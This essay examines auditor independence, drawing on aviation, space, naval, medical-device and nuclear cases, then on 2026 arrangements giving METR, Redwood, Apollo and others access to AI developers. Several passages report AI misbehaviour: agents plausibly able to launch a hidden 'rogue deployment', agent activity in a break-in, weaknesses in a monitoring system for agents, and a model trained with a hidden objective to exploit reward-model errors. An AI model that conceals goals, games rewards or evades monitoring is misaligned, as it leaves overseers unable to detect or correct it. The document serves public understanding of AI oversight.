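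Naval Reactors is a serious model for an AI developer that wants to improve its internal checks. It is much less useful to outsiders, who would have to take the organisation's word that its technical managers refuse. Naval Reactors also had decades of stable staff, familiar technology and conservative requirements, none of which a frontier AI developer has.

### The certifier that did not look at PIP's purchases

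Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while claiming to use an approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

European law required PIP to get a certificate from a "notified body", a private organisation that governments authorise to check medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008. TÜV Rheinland announced every visit and never examined the implants or PIP's business records. PIP's founder told French police that his staff hid the evidence before each visit. The French regulator discovered the fraud when it sent its own inspectors after hearing about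 unusual numbers of ruptures.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. CMS's *PIP-case* (2017) recounts that the German courts dismissed her claim twice before the country's highest civil court asked the European Court of Justice what a notified body has to do.

The European court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records, but must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if it sees evidence that a device may not comply. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, note that the court also said a notified body's purpose is to protect the people who use the devices, but left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages.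 Schmitt lost in Germany later that year.

French courts have been less consistent. An appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the highest court based its decision on TÜV Rheinland's own statement that it had checked PIP's records of raw materials. The Paris appeal court dismissed many of the claims in 2021, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021), but other appeal courts ruled very differently, and the highest court had to rule again in 2023.

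Under these rulings, a certifier's legally safest course may be to limit both what it checks and what it claims to have checked. It must act on warning signs but has no general duty to look for them, and claiming to have checked something can make it liable. The same concern arose in the economic models, where an auditor may avoid finding faults instead of concealing them. European rules now address part of this problem by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. A lead auditor also generally may not attend the same manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

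The PIP case shows that an auditor can have its own identity, its own office and even the power to withdraw a certificate, and still be of little use if it sees only what the company prepares for it. No inquiry has shown that TÜV Rheinland ignored PIP's fraud to keep a client, and the firm maintains that PIP deceived it too.

### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. These resident inspectors are the closest parallel in another industry to embedded evaluators at AI developers. They work at the plant every day and usually live nearby, but they are federal employees, and the NRC decides their pay and promotion. The plants cover most of the NRC's costs through compulsory fees, but a plant can't withhold its fee because it dislikes an inspector.

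According to FindLaw, federal rules require a nuclear plant to immediately give a resident inspector the same unfettered access as its regular employees, subject to identity, security and radiation checks. NRC regulations also require the plant to provide an office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector's work. Because the rules guarantee this access, the plant can't withdraw it in response to a harsh report.

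The NRC also tries to limit friendships between resident inspectors and plant employees. It discourages inspectors from attending social events that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationship with staff or contractors (NRC, 2022). Inspectors can stay at one plant for no more than seven years. The nuclear industry has thus long had rules about the problem Chiodo raises with AI auditors who go to the Friday drinks.

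Limiting how long NRC inspectors stay in one place has been expensive. *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, an early report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a plan to move inspectors at least every five years. Moving would have cost each inspector an average of about $7,700 beyond what the government reimbursed, and the NRC held back because it feared that many would resign. AI evaluators could move easily, but they would have only a handful of developers to move between.

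Resident inspectors can still miss problems, and the regulator that employs them can still put the plant owner's interests first. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. Inspectors at the plant had known of acid deposits two years earlier but hadn't recognised their importance. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had done so in large part to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The people who made that decision considered the owner's finances even though the owner neither paid nor promoted them.

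### Close to the work, with separate authority

In these cases, how closely an auditor worked with the builders did not determine how much the auditor depended on them. The debate about AI auditors often assumes otherwise, treating an auditor who works among the developers as necessarily less independent than one who visits from outside.

| Checker | Worked among the builders? | Who controlled its pay or budget? | Who could accept a risk or stop the work? |
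|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's delegates | Yes | Boeing | The FAA, though Boeing's managers filtered what it heard |
| Columbia's safety staff | Yes | Largely the shuttle programme | The shuttle programme's managers |
| SUBSAFE's technical authority | Yes | The Navy, outside the submarine's own programme | The technical authority |
| PIP's certifier | No | PIP, as a paying client | The certifier, by withdrawing its certificate |
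| Nuclear resident inspectors | Yes | The NRC | The NRC |

The cases suggest that a checker can safely work close to the builders if someone else controls the checker's pay and promotion, and if the builders can't decide alone to go ahead. Boeing's delegates and SUBSAFE's engineers had inside knowledge of the work. The delegates found some of the faults that mattered, including the danger of relying on one sensor, but had to raise them with people who wanted the aircraft finished. The case of PIP's certifier shows that distance from the builders doesn't by itself make a checker effective.

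AI developers and regulators may therefore be able to have auditors who are both well informed and independent. Ray Johnson of the Aerospace Corporation, which checks launches for the US Air Force, made much the same case to Congress in 2003. According to SpaceRef, his organisation is completely separate from the launch programmes it oversees but works closely with the Air Force office that runs them.

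Separate pay and authority won't correct a sincere bias, which may be why the NRC also limits its inspectors' friendships and length of stay.

### What the inquiries leave out

Government inquiries follow disasters, so their findings are easy to misread. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organisations use checkers who depend on the builders, the other 100 use independent checkers, and 1% of each group has a disaster. There would be nine disasters with dependent checkers and one with independent checkers. Investigators would find a dependent checker in 90% of disasters, even though dependence made no difference in this invented example.

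American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the FAA delegated most certification work to manufacturers' employees. In 2018, four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA liked to cite the safety record, while the House committee thought it had led to complacency, and both could be right. The record excludes the two MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines, and it also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. But the inquiries don't show how often delegation works, because nobody has investigated the thousands of occasions on which a delegate found a fault and Boeing quietly fixed it.

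Each disaster also had several causes. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus, it made wrong assumptions about how fast pilots react, and FAA offices failed to talk to one another. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, Warwick reports. The Columbia board warned against reducing such failures to a simple explanation, according to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*. Investigators also know the outcome, so a question one engineer asked in 2015 looks like a clear warning, while hundreds of other questions that came to nothing are forgotten.

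The cases are therefore good evidence of how checkers come under pressure, which the emails and surveys record directly, but they don't reliably show how often that pressure changes the result or how many disasters a different arrangement would have prevented. SUBSAFE's long record and the FAA's alternating weeks help a little because they include periods when nothing went wrong.

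## What outside assessors of AI developers have been allowed to see and publish

Outside assessors of AI developers in 2026 had only the rights that each developer agreed to give them, so the terms varied a great deal, even for the same assessor at the same company. Nuclear inspectors in the US, by contrast, have a legal right to enter the plants they inspect.

### METR's report on four companies

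METR did the broadest study, in February and March. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May, METR concluded that AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing.

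METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish. The companies had no editorial control, according to the METR posts collected in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

Companies could also leave the study without public notice. This option probably helped to bring four competitors into the same study, but the public report might not reveal whether a fifth had joined, disliked its private report and left. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with developers had shaped the work, but readers can't tell from this which findings, if any, would otherwise have been harsher.

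### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine its internal records. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days on site and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material to review that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

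Time seems to have been the tightest limit here. An assessor who can open every file but has only six days to read them may miss as much as one who sees fewer files, and may not know what it missed. The assessors also needed OpenAI to invite them back for each further visit, which it kept doing in this case.

METR's report in late August covered how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, later wrote that the assessors had revealed the scale of the incident, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). So assessors can publish bad news about a company that let them in, although OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in and couldn't have kept it quiet by refusing them access.

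### Sixty-one pages for OpenAI and a summary for everyone else

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the researchers escorted on site and gave them devices that stayed in the building.

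METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Both assessors had agreed to these terms in advance. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the assessors couldn't independently disclose what it removed, though they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

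OpenAI had a good reason to keep some details secret, since describing a weakness in a monitoring system helps anyone who wants to get past it. Hiding the fact that a redaction took place is harder to justify, because knowing about it would be of little use to an attacker but matters a lot to readers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that assessors find a serious problem in 30 of 100 assessments, and that developers remove the problem from half of those reports. Readers then see 85 clean reports, of which 15 (about 18%) conceal a serious problem, and can't tell which. If the assessors can say that the developer removed something important, readers can at least identify the reports to worry about. METR and Redwood told the public that they had found weaknesses, so their summary wasn't clean in this sense, but a less careful assessor could have published a clean one.

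OpenAI told the assessors it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem when it tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It found a way around them in six hours of expert work, and OpenAI says it then dealt with the problem. The institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Unless assessors can test again after a fix, the public has to rely on the developer's claim that it works.

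### How METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. The developer sets most of the scope of these reviews because the reviewer responds to an argument the developer wrote.

An outside reviewer can see far more than the public. For a review in March, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models and commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version. For its next review, in May, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions.

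METR revised both of these reviews after learning of changes Anthropic planned to make to its reports. Each time, it published both the original and the revision, with an appendix on the differences. This is a useful precaution because an auditor may soften a draft after discussing it with the client, and readers normally see only the final version.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request an outside review of a risk report. The Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). METR reviewed parts of that report under its own arrangement with the company.

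### What METR found at Anthropic, and what it could publish

In its largest project at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around fifteen interviews. METR also saw data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models.

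METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this, and said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI.

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had told the public about these risks in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated how much research was accelerating.

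*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two versions. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

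The public statement could be accurate and still leave readers with the wrong impression, because 1.2 and 1.97 are both less than two. Nobody outside the company could have noticed this without the private version. This is probably the best example from 2026 of what an assessor with access can add. METR made the criticism while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

METR's headline estimate is weaker evidence of its independence because it didn't contradict what Anthropic's leaders were saying. Dario Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down, and his co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

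Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its estimate, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The report also included a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

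These terms were much better than those of the summer pilot at OpenAI, but they left a serious gap in what outsiders could check. METR reported that it had seen no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible reading, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion, but the redactions prevent anyone else from assessing that evidence.

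### Where Anthropic's pledge stands

In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish. Later that week, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

Six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require redactions on narrowly defined grounds, and METR can question those redactions in public without revealing what was removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in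 AI safety push* reports that a person familiar with the talks thought Anthropic had recently become more open during them.

METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has set up three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the August risk report's section on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic was still in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

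Anthropic has kept its promise for one evaluator. It is still unclear how well the arrangement works, because the November assessment doesn't test it. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says that work on the assessment began well before the pledge and is separate from it.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently at large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on similar risks, which is the kind of contact a resident inspector needs. But unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its supervisor or ask it to leave, so METR has less authority than a bank inspector.

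### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower, and each covers a different task. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has the longest. A team of six will spend four months on four claims, quoted by thezvi:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
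- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, relevant training data, records of flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can withhold material because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

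Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless it can establish the same thing independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team stopped investigating a strange result because a launch was close. Apollo can report this if it has access to an internal message that confirms it. Otherwise, OpenAI has to confirm the embarrassing fact itself, and if it declines, Apollo can publish only that it declined. There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee may be wrong or know only part of the story, and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. But people under pressure seldom put it in writing. At Boeing, much of the evidence of pressure on delegates came from surveying them.

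METR will look for misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second assessment depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

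OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027. Transluce would then also see how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether to release a model, which would bring it much closer to examining the company's safety practices.

The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems in training, although Goodfire will also publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and the work may well be valuable, but the public shouldn't count it as a check on OpenAI.

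| Engagement | Scope | Access | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four developers (Feb–Mar) | METR's study, which companies could leave silently | Internal models and some non-public information | Companies approved the non-public evidence in a joint report |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face incident (summer) | One incident, in six days on site | Internal records | Detailed public report |
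| METR and Redwood, OpenAI pilot (Jul–Aug) | OpenAI's monitoring system | Code, documents and some staff, under escort | OpenAI could redact without disclosure; public summary only |
| METR, Anthropic's research (Aug–Oct) | Whether and why progress had sped up | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence; METR could say so |
| METR, inside Anthropic (from Oct) | Risks, incidents and practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute |
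| Apollo, OpenAI (from Nov) | Four agreed claims | Selected models and data, approved staff | OpenAI may ask for redactions; two reports planned |
| METR, OpenAI (from Nov) | One training run | Versions of the model, test and monitoring records | Report planned |
| Transluce, OpenAI (from Nov) | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results | Nothing about internal-only models |
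| Goodfire, OpenAI (from Nov) | Monitoring and debugging of training | Internal models | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Altman's promise and the open letter

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Many researchers think the November agreements don't deliver this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

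OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

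Ahmad may be right about the tools, but employees don't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, and they plausibly do, but they don't meet Altman's promise. thezvi makes the same distinction but still welcomes the agreements as a first step with credible partners.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September sets five conditions, the first of which is that evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to giving METR that control, but its arrangement with SecureBio doesn't, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

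The second condition is that developers should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain how their conclusions differ. OpenAI gives more evaluators substantial access than Anthropic does. But it has given each a separate task, so readers will seldom get two opinions on the same question.

Under the letter's third point, on transparency, redactions are allowed only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and evaluators should be able to speak freely to the company's board. Transluce's agreement falls well short of this because it bans publishing results about internal-only models. Anthropic's right to remove anything non-public from METR's November report was also broader than the letter allows, although its newer terms for METR seem closer to what the letter recommends.

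The fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, such as lawsuits or loss of funding, for unflattering findings. None of the terms described here would stop a developer from declining to invite an assessor back, which is the penalty an unpaid evaluator has most reason to fear.

The last condition is the same access that the company's highly privileged employees have, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Only METR's team at Anthropic comes close to this. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the letter's signers. They have an interest in better terms for evaluators, but most of what they ask for would also help readers judge the evaluators' work.

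### Why developers redact, and what assessors object to

Developers give three main reasons for keeping information out of public reports. Some of it could help criminals or other attackers. Some is commercially valuable, and companies worry that an evaluator's staff might take it to a rival. McCandlish added a third reason in November, arguing that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show other developers how to speed up theirs, and so increase the risk that METR was worried about.

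The worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key giving access to public models and later probed its public systems, according to METR's *Updates*. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information. An assessor that holds secrets from several developers would still be an attractive target.

The assessors don't dispute that developers have secrets worth protecting. They object that the same information is often both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the risk, so redacting it to protect the company also prevents other people from checking the assessor's work. METR accepts that its November report requires the public to trust its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish agrees that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thinks the trade-off was right.

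His argument about a roadmap may well be correct, but it's hard for outsiders to assess because they would have to read a passage to judge whether it would help a rival. Anthropic's commercial interest and its stated safety reason both favoured removing the evidence, so we can infer little from the decision about which mattered more to the company. METR's right to say what kind of evidence was missing was therefore quite valuable, even though it couldn't disclose the evidence itself.

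### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff helps assessors only if staff feel able to talk. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove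 sensitive details before sharing material, and that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and was still committed to outside evaluators.

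Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the violations were, and the researchers say it never told them either. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private. But whichever account is right, an employee who sees a colleague lose his job over how he spoke to an assessor, without knowing what the colleague said, will probably say less to the next assessor.

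Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. But in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, though with a narrower task than METR wanted. All three objected to the November terms, arguing that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have a dispute with the company, but they also know how it worked with METR.

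The open letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. Developers could reduce this problem by telling staff in writing what they may share with an assessor and whom to ask if unsure.

### What assessors miss from outside

METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can't see how good unreleased models are. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. METR estimated 1.9 times on Anthropic's benchmark index, and Infobae reports that this figure was higher because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress hadn't changed.

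A 2025 experiment compared different levels of access more directly. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective. They first taught it about mistakes made by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes. It learned to do whatever it had been taught would score well, even in ways that its training had never rewarded.

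Four teams who didn't know the objective had three days to investigate the model. Three had access to its training data and weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, as a customer can, and did not find it.

This result makes sense, because a team with the training data could search it for the documents that had taught the model about those mistakes. But with only four teams, if one was going to fail for an unrelated reason, such as having less skill, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The experiment also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, since the successful teams had both.

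The result makes OpenAI's November agreements look somewhat better than its critics suggest. METR will see successive versions of a model and records from its training, and Apollo will see training data. This is closer to what the successful teams had than to what a customer has. But OpenAI chooses the run and the data, and might unknowingly leave out the part that matters. The lack of access to Slack and free conversation matters less for finding a hidden objective in a model than for finding out whether managers ignored a warning about one.

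The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in August 2025 show what experts can do with much less access. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave cause for concern, according to Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*.

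These findings are useful. Each company gave the other credit as well as criticism, even though Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month over a possible breach of its terms. That fairness is encouraging, though each company knew the other was about to publish. The exercise didn't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, or how either company decided what was safe to release. Rivals would find it hard to go much further, since a developer that worries about METR's staff passing secrets to a competitor is unlikely to give that competitor access to its training data.

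## The money, jobs and background of AI evaluators

Most outside evaluators don't sell frontier models, so they gain nothing commercially by making one developer look worse than another. But they depend on funders and expert staff who often have connections to the developers.

### Who pays for the work

METR relies mainly on donations. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC (2026). Donors may pay this money over several years, so METR's annual income hasn't necessarily grown in proportion.

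METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. But developers give METR a lot of free use of their models, for evaluations and its other research.

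According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price for evaluations because it wants evaluation to resemble established industries. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

An evaluator that refuses fees from AI developers can still lose access to their models, and it has to find donors, who may have their own interests.

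Transluce is a nonprofit too and takes no fee from OpenAI for its pilot. Vals AI has commercial investors and grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. Anthropic pays directly for the work of Faculty, the specialist AI business that Accenture is embedding in the company. Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

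The UK AI Security Institute has the most secure funding. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million of public money, and no developer can cut its budget. The institute argues that third-party evaluations are often legitimate because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test. Its finances fit that description, but the government it belongs to also wants investment from AI companies. In 2025 the department that runs the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using their AI in public services. Like other evaluators, the institute also depends on developers to grant it access voluntarily.

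### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released it in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support only after this announcement.

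OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and could see most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. After a contractor complained publicly in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, but that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

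Epoch later specified that OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and would have the solutions to all but 50 of them, which Epoch was holding back. A holdout set like this lets an evaluator check whether a model has trained on the answers. If a model solves 25% of the problems whose solutions the developer has, it should solve about 12 of the 50 held back. The chance of it solving five or fewer through bad luck alone is below 1%. SecureBio also keeps private holdout sets for its own evaluations.

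In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved only about 10% of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated in December, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed any result that Epoch published, and Epoch published the lower score. The harm was that for several weeks readers thought FrontierMath was independent, when OpenAI, whose model scored highest, had commissioned it and held most of the answers. Epoch couldn't have corrected readers without breaking its contract. A rule requiring evaluators to disclose their funders therefore has to apply before they sign a confidentiality agreement.

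### Moving between developers and evaluators

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing AI evaluations. She described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and thought she could push for safety more effectively from outside.

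Barnes's case shows why an evaluator's former job at a developer is hard to interpret. She may still have friends at OpenAI and see some things as its engineers do, but she left partly because she disagreed with the company. A former employee can be too lenient or too harsh, but usually knows far more than an outsider about where to look.

Such moves are common in the field. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that OpenAI alumni also founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on standards for AI audits. Others move towards industry, as Besiroglu did when he left Epoch in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models.

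A future job is a more direct conflict of interest than a past one, because the evaluator can still lose it. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to disclosures in METR's own report cited by Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. METR offers base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, according to its *Careers* page, but a nonprofit can't offer shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Taking the evaluator off the assessment when the talks began would have been a simple precaution, though the disclosure doesn't show that they softened anything.

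Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it could also make evaluators more dependent on that one company, since they would have more to lose if it ended the arrangement.

### Shares in the company under review

Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies they used to work for. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor should own no direct equity in the developer under audit, and should disclose indirect holdings, such as units in a fund that owns the shares. Other people on the audit may keep their shares if they disclose them. (This is looser than a sentence in the main text of the same paper, which recommends that individual auditors have no direct financial stake at all.)

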